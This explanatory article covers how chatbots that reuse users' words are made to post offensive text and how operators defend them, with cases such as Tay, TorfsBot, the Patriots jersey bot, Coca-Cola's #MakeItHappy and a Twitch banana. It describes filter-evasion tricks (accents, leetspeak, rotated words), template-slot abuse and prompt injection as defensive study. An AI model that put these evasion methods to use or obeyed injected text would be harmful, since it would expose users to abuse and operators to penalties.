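# Chatbots that repeat their users' words: how they are made to say offensive things, and the defences

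## How users' words get into a chatbot's output

Many chatbots take part of their output from the people they talk to. Some repeat a user's message or insert a user's word into a ready-made sentence. Others store messages for later, retrain on them, or use a whole public thread as input for a reply. In each case, a stranger can supply words that the bot's maker never chose, and those words then appear under the maker's account.

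Chatbots have repeated their users' words from the beginning. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, matched patterns in a user's sentence and repeated parts of it in the reply. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes this as parroting. ELIZA conversed with one person at a time, so only the person who typed an insult saw it repeated. When a bot posts from a public account, a stranger can use the same mechanism to make somebody else's account offend people. Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 because of the offensive language it produced.

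### A corpus of six words

A corpus is the body of text from which a bot takes its words and sentence patterns. For example, a bot whose corpus is "The rose forgives the rain" and "The snail forgives nobody" has a vocabulary of only six words: the, rose, forgives, rain, snail and nobody.

A Markov chain can make new sentences out of these. It is a text generator that picks each word according to how often that word followed the preceding few words in the corpus. If the gardener's program looks back one word, it finds "the" once and "nobody" once after "forgives", so it chooses each half the time. After "the" it has three equally likely options. It can therefore produce "The snail forgives the rain", which the gardener never wrote. If it looks back two words, it can only repeat the two original sentences. Winters (2019), in *Generating Philosophical Statements using Interpolated Markov Models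 and Dynamic Templates*, describes the same trade-off in real bots, where looking back further improves grammar and reduces randomness but leads to more plagiarism and less originality.

Another method is the template, a sentence with one or more gaps (slots) that the program fills with chosen words. The bot can turn its second sentence into the template "The ___ forgives nobody", then fill the slot with a noun from the corpus to produce "The rose forgives nobody".

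Suppose a user types "My neighbour hates the rain". The word "rain" is in the corpus, but "neighbour" is an out-of-corpus word, one that is not in the corpus and can reach the output only if a user supplies it. The whole message is untrusted text, meaning that the bot's operator has not vetted its writer. If the program takes "neighbour" from the message and puts it into the slot, the reply is "The neighbour forgives nobody". This is better than any reply the corpus alone could give, because it concerns what the user was talking about. But if the user had typed a slur instead of "neighbour", the program would have posted "The [slur] forgives nobody". Winters considered this method for the replies of his Twitter bot, TorfsBot, and judged it dangerous because attackers might use it "to make the bot behave offensively and break platform guidelines".

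### What a closed vocabulary guarantees

If a chatbot draws every word from a fixed corpus, its maker can list and check the whole vocabulary before launch, even if it contains tens of thousands of words. The check remains valid until someone changes the corpus. Once users can add words, the maker cannot check them all in advance, because users can type anything, including misspellings and newly coined insults. The operator then has to judge each word as it arrives, normally with a program and within seconds, while users can keep trying to get offensive words through.

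Creators can inspect a word list for slurs, but they don't always do so. The Outline's *The bot that tweeted “fuck” in front of every word was doomed* describes a bot that worked through an English dictionary until Twitter suspended it for posting a racial slur. The slur came not from a user but from the word list the creators had uploaded, which was based on one from SIL International, a Christian organisation. One of the creators told The Outline that the account had already received several warnings and a temporary suspension, and that removing words would have undercut the concept. He had added words of his own for comic effect, so the list could be edited.

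A closed vocabulary keeps slurs out of a chatbot's output, but inspecting the vocabulary does little about what an innocent phrase can mean as a reply. "I agree with you" contains no word that a careful maker would remove, but it is offensive as an answer to a hateful statement. Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect and distinguish it from the instigator effect, in which the system itself generates the harmful content. One of their examples is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which replied "Heck women" when a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work.

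### Five routes from user to output

The most direct route is verbatim echo, in which the bot repeats a user's text unchanged. Examples are a "repeat after me" command and text-to-speech on a live stream, which reads viewers' messages aloud. The attacker controls the entire wording, including whom it insults, and the message reaches the bot's audience under the bot's name.

When a bot inserts a user's words into a template, the attacker controls less of the output, only a word or short phrase inside a sentence written by the bot's maker. That sentence can make the output worse by turning a bare slur into a claim about a group of people. A bot that opens its replies with "Thanks, ___!" will also post whatever the other person has chosen as a display name. X (formerly Twitter) recommends in its *Automation rules* (2026) that operators of reply bots filter for sensitive language in handles and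 display names as well as in the text of posts. Under its *Abusive profile information* policy, X permanently suspends an account on the first violation for a slur in its username or display name, but a bot may greet the account before anyone has reported it.

Some bots store what users type and repeat it later. A user may teach the bot a fixed answer to a greeting, or the bot may save every message and retrieve one when someone types something similar. The person who receives the stored line is often not the one who wrote it, and may only have said hello. An operator who knows about the entry can delete it.

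In dialogue-based learning, an operator periodically retrains a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users. Training changes the model's numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a single message, so erasing an offending conversation later does not change the model. However, one message among many thousands may have no noticeable effect, and an attacker has to wait for the next training round to find out.

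The fifth route is the text that a language model takes as input before it replies, which includes the user's message, the thread above it and sometimes a web page. The model computes its reply from all of this, so a phrase far up the thread can reappear in the answer. An attacker can also phrase the text as a command. When a model follows text from a user or a web page as if it were an instruction from its operator, this is called prompt injection. The notion of an out-of-corpus word is much less useful here, because the training data of a model trained on large parts of the internet usually contains the slurs already. The user's text makes them more likely to appear instead of supplying them. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues generated prompts that made a neural dialogue model output offensive terms chosen in advance. They also cite evidence that a model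 trained on cleaned data may produce less toxic text unprompted but still produce it when given the right prompt.

The routes differ in speed, persistence and reach.

| Route | When the effect shows | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim echo | At once | One output, though a public post stays up until someone deletes it | The typist in a private chat; the whole audience on a public account |
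| Template slot | At once | As for echo, unless the bot also saves the word | As for echo |
| Storage for reuse | When a later message calls up the stored text | Until the operator deletes the entry | Anyone whose message calls it up, if users share one store |
| Retraining | After the next training round | Until the operator restores an older model or successfully retrains this one | Potentially every user, with some probability in each reply |
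| Text before the reply | In the next reply | As long as the text remains part of the input | The typist in a private chat; all readers of a public thread |

Storage and retraining can therefore carry offensive text from one user's private conversation into the bot's replies to other people. An operator who reviews only the bot's public posts will not see that text when it enters. A single bot can also take in users' words by several of these routes at once. If it inserts them into its posts and later retrains on those posts, an offensive phrase that would have appeared once can keep recurring.

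### Who answers for a bot's posts

Platforms enforce their rules against the account that posts, so a bot's account can be penalised for an offensive post even if a user supplied the words. How much it helps the operator to point this out depends on the platform.

X's general rules forbid users to attack other people on the basis of eleven characteristics, including race, caste, religious affiliation, gender identity and disability. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) policy also forbids maliciously targeting individuals. Penalties range from reduced visibility and compulsory removal of the post to suspension. The automation rules, which X updated in April 2026, apply these prohibitions to bots and ban automated activity that "encourages, promotes, or incites abuse, violence, hateful conduct, or harassment". They make account holders "ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account",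 including actions by third-party applications, with no exception for words that came from somebody else. Twitter's *Automation rules and best practices* (2016), updated on 7 April of that year, the month after Tay, had nearly the same wording on responsibility.

X also allows automated replies only to users who have asked for contact or clearly signalled that they want it, for example by replying to the bot, and limits the bot to one reply per interaction. A bot may use profanity only if the recipient has clearly indicated in advance that they want it. Operators need X's written approval before they start an AI reply bot. These conditions protect bystanders more than they hinder attackers, who can opt in by writing to the bot. X's developer guidelines also require a label marking the account as automated, a profile text naming the operator, and a link to an account that a human manages,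 so anyone who sees a slur from a compliant bot can tell who runs it.

The live-streaming service Twitch has more detailed content rules and gives operators more leeway. As of December 2025, its *Community Guidelines* prohibit behaviour motivated by hatred, prejudice or intolerance toward people with protected characteristics. They also ban hateful slurs "either untargeted or directed towards another individual", and the examples apply regardless of the user's intent. There are exceptions for reclaimed words, song lyrics, satire and reporting abuse, but most require a clear purpose or context. Either is hard to show when a program has inserted a stranger's noun into a template. Twitch keeps its list of prohibited slurs secret to avoid helping people evade it, so operators cannot copy it into their own filters.

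Twitch holds streamers responsible for everything that appears on their streams, including viewers' contributions. It says it will not suspend broadcasters who act in good faith to remove abuse from third parties, for instance with AutoMod (Twitch's automatic chat filter), timeouts and bans. A streamer who makes no attempt to moderate hateful content faces suspension. Twitch (2018) had earlier applied this standard to text-to-speech in a published answer that advised streamers to use a word filter or a delay before messages play. That answer fits programs that repeat viewers' words verbatim better than those that rework the words and speak them as a character of their own, because reworking makes it hard to separate third-party abuse from the channel's own content. Twitch does not extend the same leniency to prohibited sexual content, and suspends the account even if the streamer shared it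 by accident.

Discord, a group chat service, makes developers responsible for ensuring that nobody uses their applications to break Discord's terms, under a developer policy that took effect on 8 July 2024 (Discord, 2024). On that wording, a user who gets a bot to post a slur creates a problem for the bot's developer as well as for himself. Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025), revised on 29 August with changes effective from 29 September, cover apps as well as users' own content and behaviour. Its *Brand Partnership Guidelines* define hate speech as expression that, among other things, denigrates, vilifies or dehumanises.

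### What attackers want

People who feed slurs to bots pursue different ends, and a defence can work against one of them and fail against another.

Some attackers want to embarrass the operator. A screenshot of a single output is enough, and deleting the post a minute later changes little. If a company's account endorses a dictator, the post may make the news even if it violates no platform policy. Echo and template slots suit this aim best because they work immediately and the output is largely in the attacker's own words.

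Other attackers want the platform to suspend the chatbot's account. They need a clear violation, and they need the platform's staff to notice it, which an attacker can arrange by reporting the post. On Twitch, the operator's earlier conduct then matters a great deal, because a filter is evidence of good faith even if it missed one slur. X's automation rules offer no comparable protection, although under its harassment policy X does consider the severity of the violation and the account's previous record.

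A third group uses the bot to hurt other users. The attacker may plant a line that the bot will later produce for strangers, or have it repeat an insult that mentions a particular person. The abuse then comes from an account the victim may have trusted, while the attacker's account stays hidden. Dinan and colleagues distinguish the short-term harm of feeling insulted from the long-term harm of reinforced stereotypes, and a bot with many users can cause both even if nobody targets a particular victim. Showing each reply only to the person who prompted it prevents much of this harm, as long as the bot neither stores what users type nor retrains on it. That person can still embarrass the operator by publishing a screenshot.

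## TorfsBot: a Twitter bot limited to its own vocabulary

TorfsBot is a Dutch-language Twitter bot that imitates Rik Torfs, a Belgian professor and former rector of KU Leuven, whose tweets are witty and half philosophical. Winters built it from Torfs's tweets and newspaper columns, and by 2019 it had more than 850 followers. It posts its own statements and replies to people who write to it. Winters already had a program that could work users' words into the bot's replies, but he decided not to use it for that purpose.

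### How a dynamic template works

Thousands of Twitter bots fill templates that their makers wrote by hand. Winters finds this tedious, and thinks that a small stock of templates tends to turn an imitation into a caricature. Each time his program runs, it turns an existing sentence into a new template, which he calls a dynamic template.

The program needs a base text, which supplies the structure of the sentence, and a content text, which supplies new words. For TorfsBot's own posts, the base text is one of Torfs's tweets and the content text is a few consecutive lines from his columns. The program then works through these steps:

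1. It picks a base text and a content text at random.
2. It gives the words in both texts a part-of-speech tag, which is a label for a word's grammatical type, such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb".
3. It rules out some words of the base text. Auxiliary verbs and other structural words have to stay because the grammar depends on them. A word also stays if the content text has no word with the same tag.
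4. It sorts the remaining words of the base text by how common they are, with the rarest first, because rare words usually carry the topic of a sentence.
5. Starting with the rarest, it replaces each word with a randomly chosen word from the content text that has the same tag.
6. It stops when it has replaced enough words (about one for every 25 characters) and the next word on the list is too common to be worth replacing.

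The last step of the paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison, so the program would carry on through common words and stop at rare ones. Winters's prose description is a better guide for anyone rebuilding the algorithm.

Winters gives an example he translated from Dutch. The base text was Torfs's tweet "Are there also atheists that don't believe in atheism?" The content text was a fragment of a column containing the phrases "former Supreme Being" and "Norse popes". The program replaced "atheists" with "popes", another plural noun, and "atheism" with "supreme being", which is a single noun in Dutch. TorfsBot then posted "Are there also popes that do not believe in the supreme being?" All the words came from Torfs's own texts, though he never wrote that sentence.

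### If a user supplies the content text

Winters could have made this program answer people by using the user's message as the content text instead of the column. Suppose the base text is again the tweet about atheists, and a user writes "I really can't stand [slur]", where the placeholder stands for a plural noun. That is the only noun in the message, so the random choice in step 5 can only replace "atheists" with it. "Atheism" stays because the message has no singular noun to replace it. The bot replies "Are there also [slur] that don't believe in atheism?", using the user's slur as if it were an ordinary name for a group of people.

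The steps that make the output readable also help the attacker. Matching the tags ensures that the slur fits the grammar. Replacing the rarest words first puts the slur where a topic word was, so the sentence becomes about the people it insults. The slur never occurs in Torfs's writing, but this doesn't matter because the program ranks only the words of the base text by frequency. If the message contained four plural nouns, including the slur, the program would put the slur into a given plural slot only one time in four, but the user can avoid this by typing fewer nouns.

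The user cannot choose the base tweet, and the slur does not appear if the program draws one without a plural noun, but this only delays a persistent attacker. If three in ten base tweets had a plural noun that the program could replace, ten such messages would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Winters mentions this danger in one sentence, as a reason for designing the replies differently, and reports no attack or test. The lack of an experiment does little to weaken the warning, because the attack follows directly from the algorithm, but nobody knows how often strangers would have tried it on a small Dutch bot. The danger depends entirely on where the content text comes from. TorfsBot kept using dynamic templates for its own posts, with Torfs's columns as the content.

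### Choosing a reply instead of building one

To produce replies, Winters kept the text generator unchanged and used the conversation only to choose among the sentences it had generated. He reasoned that philosophical statements are stereotypically vague and only loosely related to what came before, so a sentence generated without using the user's message can still pass as a reply.

The bot generates sentences with what Winters calls an interpolated Markov model, which combines several Markov chains. For instance, one chain looks back two words, another three and another four. Each chain lists possible next words and how many times each one followed the preceding words in the training text. The program multiplies each chain's counts by that chain's weight, adds up the results for each word, and picks the next word at random in proportion to the totals. Winters gives 1, 200 and 400 as example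 weights.

Suppose the two-word chain has recorded "doubt" 30 times and "pray" 10 times, while each of the longer chains has recorded only "pray", once. "Doubt" then has a total of 30, and "pray" has 10 + 200 + 400 = 610, so the program picks "pray" about 95% of the time. The longer chains keep the sentence grammatical, and the shortest one sometimes allows an unexpected word. A word that Torfs never used has a total of zero, whatever the user types.

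For each reply, the program generates thousands of candidates in this way, which is practical because Markov chains are fast. It then weights each word in the conversation. Words from the user's latest message get the highest weight, and the weight falls steadily for the user's earlier messages, but never below one. Words from the bot's own messages get a weight of one, and the program ignores anything more than ten replies back. If a word occurs in several messages, the program adds up its weights.

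Winters describes the scoring of candidates in prose. As a formula it looks like this:

score = (sum of W ÷ U over all shared words) ÷ (1 + difference in length)

The shared words are those that occur in both the candidate and the conversation. W is a word's weight in the conversation, and U is the number of times it occurs in the corpus, so a rare word counts for more than a common one. The difference in length is between the candidate and the last message. Winters makes the score inversely proportional to this difference, so the bot favours replies about as long as the message it is answering. The added 1 is not in his description, but it prevents division by zero when the two lengths are equal.

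Suppose TorfsBot has posted "Faith begins where the agenda ends" and a user has answered "My bishop never looks at his agenda". If words in the user's message have a weight of 10, "agenda" has a weight of 11, because the bot used it too. The corpus counts in this example are also invented.

| Shared word | W | U | W ÷ U |
|---|---|---|---|
| bishop | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| never | 10 | 400 | 0.025 |
| agenda | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
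| his | 10 | 800 | 0.0125 |

One candidate is "A bishop without doubts is never lonely". It shares "bishop" and "never" with the conversation and has seven words, as many as the user's message, so it scores 0.525. The other is "Whoever empties his agenda has time for doubt". It shares "his" and "agenda", which add up to about 2.21, but it is one word longer than the user's message, so the program divides by two to get 1.11. The second candidate has the higher score and becomes the reply. If it had been twelve words long, its score would have dropped to 0.37 and the first candidate would have been chosen.

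A slur in the user's message gets a weight of 10, like any other word. If the slur does not occur in Torfs's writing, no candidate contains it, so it adds nothing to any score.

Winters also considered a third method, biasing the Markov model towards words related to the conversation while it writes. If "bishop" is normally the next word 1% of the time and the program multiplies its total by 50, the probability rises to about 34%. Winters objected on grounds of quality, because the generator might overuse certain rare words. The method would exclude words outside the corpus just as well, because multiplying a total of zero still gives zero. But it would let the user's message influence the choice of every word in the reply.

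### Offensive sentences made of harmless words

Winters does not mention checking Torfs's tweets and columns for slurs, but a professor who publishes under his own name is unlikely to have used many. The harder problem is that a program can combine harmless words into something offensive without a user's help.

The clothing company Solid Gold Bomb used a script to fill the T-shirt slogan "Keep Calm and ___" with words from a dictionary. Gizmodo reported that the results paired violent verbs with "her", "him" and "them". One shirt read "Keep Calm and Knife Her", a phrase that a list of forbidden words would have missed because no reasonable list would include "knife" or "her". According to the Washington Examiner, Amazon's British site no longer carried the shirts or the retailer's 8,425 other items afterwards. Solid Gold Bomb blamed a computer error.

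A case from February 2015 is closer to TorfsBot, because the bot's corpus was one person's tweets. According to Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police*, the Amsterdam developer Jeffry van der Goot owned a Twitter bot that cut his tweets into random chunks and recombined them. One result sounded like a death threat and mentioned an upcoming event in Amsterdam. The police questioned van der Goot and asked him to delete the bot, which he did. The bot had been replying to another bot, so no human had provoked it. The story rests on van der Goot's own account, and Splinter said it could be a hoax.

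Van der Goot had not written the program either. Malwarebytes' *Bots Versus Cops, the Twitter Edition* (2015) reports that another Twitter user had coded it and given it to him. The police still went to the account's owner, as platforms do when they enforce their rules.

Neither case shows how often such accidents happen. Darius Kazemi made @TwoHeadlines, a Twitter bot that swaps the subjects of two news headlines. In *Transphobic joke detection*, Kazemi (2015) estimated that about 1 in 200 of its jokes were transphobic, or one every couple of weeks. Typically the bot would combine a male celebrity's name with a headline about a woman's red-carpet dress, both harmless separately.

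Kazemi wrote a filter for this pattern. It checks whether the first word of each subject is probably a man's or a woman's name, and blocks the swap if the two differ. It makes some odd mistakes, such as blocking a swap of "Star Wars" with "Sean Combs" because Star is a woman's name. Kazemi did not mind losing ten possibly good jokes to stop one that was definitely bad. Because the filter examines the combination, it can catch what a word list would miss. But he could write it only because he already knew which combination to look for, and he did not claim that it would catch every transphobic joke, let alone other kinds of abuse.

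### How far a user can steer the choice

Because TorfsBot generates thousands of candidates for every reply, even a very rare kind of bad sentence is likely to turn up among them. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is unacceptable, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that a batch of 2,000 contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. This is an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success with one message, because the bad candidate must also beat the other 1,999. If the user's message had no influence on which candidate won, the chance would be only 1 in 1,000. The real figure lies somewhere between the two and depends on how well the attacker can make the program prefer one particular sentence.

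The scoring rule helps the attacker do this because it strongly favours rare words. In the example above, a word that occurs only once in the corpus would add 10 to a candidate's score before the adjustment for length, compared with 0.5 for "bishop". Such words are not hard to find, because Torfs's tweets and columns were published, as was the bot's code. Winters's code repository for *TorfsBot* omits the training texts for copyright reasons but links to a script for downloading tweets.

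However, a rare word comes with some of the words that surrounded it in the corpus. If the shortest chain looks back two words, a word that occurs once in the corpus can only follow the two words that preceded it there. The next two words are also fixed, because the corpus contains only one continuation. In the middle of a sentence, that makes five consecutive words that Torfs wrote. An attacker who names a rare word therefore gets a fragment of Torfs's own writing and has to rely on chance to make the rest of the sentence offensive.

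When a candidate post is too long, TorfsBot's program cuts sentences from the middle and keeps the first and the last, which may have little to do with each other. The program also discards any candidate that appears word for word in the corpus, so it never posts a whole statement exactly as Torfs wrote it. Both steps make the bot funnier and more original, but they also take its posts further from sentences that a human author was willing to publish.

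The scoring rule can also cause the yea-sayer effect, because the program prefers candidates that share rare words with the user's message and does not check whether a candidate agrees with the message. If a user writes something hateful about a religious group that Torfs has also written about, the bot will probably answer with a sentence about that group.

An operator could reduce these risks by filtering the candidates before scoring them. Winters does not describe such a filter, but it would suit his method, because losing some harmless sentences matters little when there are thousands more. If a filter caught nine in ten of the unacceptable candidates and also rejected a tenth of the harmless ones, the program would still have about 1,800 sentences to choose from, and the chance that an unacceptable one remained would fall from 86% to about 18%. Generating only 100 candidates would bring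 the chance below 10% even without a filter, but the best of 100 sentences will usually fit the conversation less well than the best of 2,000.

### Names, dates and quotations from the news

TorfsBot takes some words from outside its corpus. Old tweets refer to old events, so Winters added a step he calls news insertion to make the generated text sound current. The program replaces full dates, months and years with a date, or part of one, from the next one to four days. It recognises names by capital letters in unexpected places and keeps those that Torfs uses often. It replaces the others with names from an article on the front page of a news website, preferring an article whose vocabulary resembles the corpus. It also replaces any quotation of more than three words with one from the article, if the article contains one.

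Winters applies this step to both kinds of generated posts. He does not say whether replies also include news insertion, but he writes that the bot first generates statements as it normally does, which suggests that they do. If so, a reply can contain words that neither Torfs nor the user wrote.

A stranger would find it hard to plant a slur on the front page of a news website, so a bot that takes its words from there is much harder to exploit than one that fills a template from a user's message. But journalists quote people who say hateful things, and they name victims as well as politicians. The bot takes the quotation or name without the article's explanation of who said what and why it matters, and places it in a sentence about something else, much as @TwoHeadlines did with its headlines.

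News insertion could make a hostile-sounding sentence look more like a threat, because it can add a real person's name and tomorrow's date. Van der Goot's bot alarmed the police with a threatening sentence that mentioned an upcoming event. An operator who wants the guarantee of a closed vocabulary would have to switch news insertion off for replies, or at least restrict it to checked names. Switching it off would leave Torfs's old names and dates in the replies, so they would sound less current.

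### What Winters measured

Winters evaluated TorfsBot by counting likes and retweets on 8,582 tweets from September 2016 to April 2019. (The counts for the three types of tweet actually add up to 8,602, and he does not explain the difference.)

| Type of tweet | Number | Average likes and retweets |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated Markov model | 2,375 | 1.11 |
| Dynamic templates | 1,956 | 0.77 |
| Replies | 4,271 | 0.23 |
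| Replies without one very active user | 2,388 | 0.39 |

Among the bot's own posts, people preferred the Markov model to the dynamic templates. Winters suggests that readers notice a word that cannot follow the one before it more easily than an error in a complicated sentence, and then lose faith in the statement's wisdom. This comparison has little bearing on the replies, which all came from the Markov model. Winters gives no figures for replies built from users' words, so his evaluation cannot show how much relevance the replies lost for the sake of safety. The lower average for replies also proves little, since fewer people usually see a reply than a post.

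He also did not measure offensiveness. Likes and retweets are not a substitute for measuring it, because people also share embarrassing posts. A later study, *TorfsBot or Not?*, asked Twitter users in about 500 daily polls whether a tweet came from Torfs or from the bot, and also measured believability and engagement. People answered correctly in 71% of the 43,000 votes, and the majority was wrong in 14% of the polls. A bot that imitates a living person this well can damage that person's reputation as well as its operator's. Someone who sees an offensive sentence in a screenshot without the account name might well believe that Torfs wrote it.

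One user received 1,883 of the bot's 4,271 replies. Winters treated this number as an outlier, but it is the most telling one for security because it shows how many attempts the bot allowed one account. There is no sign that this user meant any harm. At the illustrative rate of 1 unacceptable sentence in 1,000, a user who received that many replies would have an 85% chance of seeing at least one, even without any skill at steering the bot.

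### Sibling bots that do reuse users' words

Winters was less strict with some of his other bots. *Modelling Mutually Interactive Fictional Character Conversational Agents* (Winters, 2019) describes six Twitter bots based on *Samson & Gert*, a Belgian children's television show about a talking dog and his owner. Several insert words from other people's tweets into templates, because the jokes depend on it.

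SamsonBot plays the dog, who mishears difficult words. Unless a tweet is a yes/no question or resembles a song from the show, the bot garbles the tweet's longest word and asks what it means. GertBot, as the owner, then repeats the word correctly and adds a definition from Wiktionary. OctaafBot plays a boastful shopkeeper who claims to be a specialist in whatever anyone mentions. In one conversation, a user praised whoever had programmed SamsonBot. SamsonBot garbled "programmed", GertBot corrected it and explained that it meant writing a computer program, and OctaafBot said this was one of his specialities.

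The same chain could have spread a slur from one account to the next. SamsonBot therefore checks tweets for profanities first and ignores any that contain them. *OctaafBot & JeannineBot* (Winters, 2018), the project's download page, mentions a similar blocklist of words the bots may not use for OctaafBot and for JeannineBot, the shopkeeper's mother. Winters also limited the bots to answering about 5% of one another's tweets, so that they would not get stuck in an endless exchange. That limit would also have slowed the spread of a bad word, but the bots still answered other users' tweets whenever they could find a suitable reply.

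As Winters describes it, SamsonBot checks the incoming tweet but not the garbled version it produces. To garble a word, the program looks for one or two other words with nearly the same spelling, giving extra weight to the vowels so that the result sounds similar. A harmless word could therefore become an obscene one if the obscene word is in the program's word list. SamsonBot also garbles the user's name, and Winters does not mention a check on names, although users choose them as freely as their words.

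AlbertoBot, which plays a hairdresser who thinks only of food, has a stronger safeguard, apparently a by-product of the joke. It looks up the words of a tweet on a Dutch cooking website and raves about those that turn out to be food. The website works as an allowlist, because the bot takes no other words from a user. A slur can pass only if it is part of the name of a dish, as in a few old recipes. This works because AlbertoBot has only one subject. OctaafBot must be able to boast about anything, so its list would have to cover almost every human activity.

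In September 2019, the six bots each had between 63 and 180 followers. Winters reports many friendly and unexpected exchanges, but not how many tweets the filters stopped or whether anything offensive got through.

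## Brand campaigns and a talking banana: bots that post users' text

OctaafBot and its related bots had fewer than 200 followers each, so few people would have seen a slur that their filters missed. The New England Patriots, an American football team, had a million followers when their account posted a slur on 13 November 2014.

### A username on a jersey

The New England Patriots were celebrating being the first NFL team to reach a million Twitter followers, and asked fans to retweet a message about it. ABC7 Chicago's *New England Patriots apologize for offensive tweet* (2014) explained that an automated system replied to each retweet by posting a picture of a Patriots jersey with the fan's username on the back. The fan site PatsFans.com reproduced the one it received in *Patriots Social Media Snafu Should Put Focus on the Bigger Issue* (2014). Fans had retweeted the message more than 8,500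 times by early the next morning, according to Scripps News' *Auto-Replied Racial Slur Ruins Patriots Twitter Celebration*. One fan's username was a racial slur, and the system put it on a jersey as it did with any other username.

In an apology quoted in Boston 25 News' *Patriots apologize after thanking racist tweeter*, the team said, "Our filtering system failed and we will be more vigilant in the future." It did not explain how the filter worked. Usernames are hard to filter because Twitter does not allow spaces in them, so people run words together. A filter that matches only whole words will miss a slur inside a longer name, while one that searches inside words will reject some innocent names.

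The Associated Press reported that the team quickly deleted the post, but Beck wrote in *Patriots’ #1MillionPatriots Twitter Celebration Interrupted By A Racist Troll* that it stayed up for more than an hour and collected a troubling number of retweets. The Patriots also switched the system off. If the system posted 8,500 jerseys and only one was offensive, 99.99% of its output was harmless, but the offensive one still made the national news. The promotion didn't require instant replies, and a person spending two seconds on each of 8,500 names could have checked them all in less than five hours.

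### Coca-Cola and *Mein Kampf*

Coca-Cola launched its #MakeItHappy campaign during the Super Bowl in February 2015. It asked people to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag. A program then arranged the words of the negative tweet into a cheerful picture in which they were still legible, and Coca-Cola's account posted it.

Max Read, who was editor-in-chief of the gossip site Gawker at the time, recalled about eight years later that his colleague Caity Weaver had realised anyone could use this to make Coca-Cola's account post whatever they wanted. She tried it with a well-known white nationalist slogan, and the account posted it in the shape of a balloon dog. A report by JTA (2015), a Jewish news agency, suggests that Gawker only came across this tweet, but Read's account is first-hand. Another colleague, Adam Pash, then built a bot called @MeinCoke, which sent Coca-Cola the opening of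 Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line. Business Insider showed a reply that arranged a sentence about the territory of the Reich in the shape of a cat playing the drums. The replies reproduced in The Daily Meal's *Coca-Cola Learns A Lesson About Automated Marketing* also included a request to retweet them "to make people :)".

Reports from the time do not describe Coca-Cola's filter in detail. A list of slurs would have caught little, because the slogan and the quoted lines use ordinary words. A stricter filter would have conflicted with the purpose of the campaign, which invited people to submit hateful tweets. Coca-Cola could have added the slogan and the text of *Mein Kampf* to a list of forbidden phrases, but only if somebody had thought of them beforehand. A limit on how many pictures one account could request would have been more useful, since all the lines from the book came from @MeinCoke.

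The bot ran for several hours before Coca-Cola's social media team noticed, according to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015). Marketing Mag's *Coca-Cola quotes Hitler, ditches #MakeItHappy Twitter campaign* reported that Gawker's post about the prank reproduced 14 of the pictures. Coca-Cola ended the promotion and deleted the tweets. Its spokeswoman told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Gawker had "made it a mission to break the system". Gawker had used the hashtag as the company asked people to, without breaking into anything, but with text that the company did not expect.

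Coca-Cola was more careful when it later let customers order bottles with a name on the label. The order form rejected "Hitler" and "Osama", but Read ordered and received bottles labelled "Himmler", "Goering" and "Usama", another spelling of Osama. The list of blocked words lacked the first two names and the alternative spelling. Attackers can invent new spellings much faster than anyone can list them.

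### The raid on the banana

Mike Nichols, who describes himself as an inventor of useless things, put a talking banana on Twitch, where it danced in front of a camera and read aloud whatever viewers typed into the chat. Kotaku's *Racist Twitch Trolls Defeated By Talking Banana* gives the fullest account, drawing on a video by Nichols and emails from him.

One night the small channel's audience suddenly grew to 600 after a popular streamer called Greekgodx sent his viewers there. He left when the messages turned racist, but some of his followers stayed. Nichols had noticed the crowd, thought little of it and gone to bed. By morning, Twitch had banned the channel for 24 hours and given it a permanent strike. According to Nichols, Twitch permanently bans a channel after three strikes. Hackaday (2018) mentions a second permanent strike, but Kotaku, which quotes Nichols directly, reports only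 one.

The banana already had a word filter, but the raiders got round it. The ban removed the footage, so Nichols could not watch what had happened, but his program had saved every message that people tried to make the banana say, including the ones that worked. From this log, he learned which trick to fix first.

The tricks are easier to follow with a harmless word, so suppose "lettuce" is the worst insult in English and the only word on the banana's blocklist.

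### Accented letters

The raiders first used accents, as in "lèttucé". A program that compares characters treats "é" and "e" as different, so it finds no match. The synthetic voice still says something close to "lettuce". During the ban, Nichols changed the program to remove accents before it checked a message. He also added the raiders' made-up spellings to his list.

Removing accents is a form of normalisation, which means reducing variant spellings to one form before matching. It is simple to program because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, lets software split most accented letters into a plain letter and a separate accent mark, which the program then discards. This causes trouble in languages where the mark changes a word's meaning. The Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus), so a filter with a Spanish word list might block people wishing each other a happy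 new year.

Digits and symbols that replace letters are harder to normalise, because some can stand for more than one letter. The npm package *unleet* turns "1337 $P33K" into four phrases, since the 1 can be an "i" or an "l" and the dollar sign an "s" or a "z". The filter has to check all four. A message with ten such symbols would have 1,024 readings. Look-alike symbols are more dangerous for bots that post text than for the banana, because a reader recognises the shape of the word, while a synthetic voice may say the symbol's name.

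### Rotated words and spaces

When the banana came back, the raiders moved the first letter of the word to the end and repeated the result. "Lettuce", for example, becomes "ettucel", which means nothing and is not on the list. But a voice that reads "ettucel ettucel ettucel" quickly will say "lettuce" twice, across the gaps between the words.

Nichols had the program remove all the spaces and then search again. "Ettucelettucel" contains "lettuce", so the filter catches it. This step also finds a word typed with a space between every letter.

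However, removing spaces creates words that nobody wrote. If "ass" is on the list, the filter will block "as she left", because "asshe" contains it, as well as "as soon" and "as such". Most word filters avoid such errors by matching only whole words, but a filter can't do that after it has deleted the spaces. Searching inside words causes similar errors even when the spaces are kept. In 2001, a Yahoo email filter meant to stop harmful code replaced "eval" with "review" inside other words, which changed "medieval" to "medireview", as Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* recounts. Names can also produce false matches. Another filter, npm's *pottymouth*, exempts "Cassandra", but its makers warn that it still catches "Fatima".

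A streamer can reduce these errors by ignoring spaces only when searching for slurs, which can make him lose his channel, and keeping the spaces when searching for milder words.

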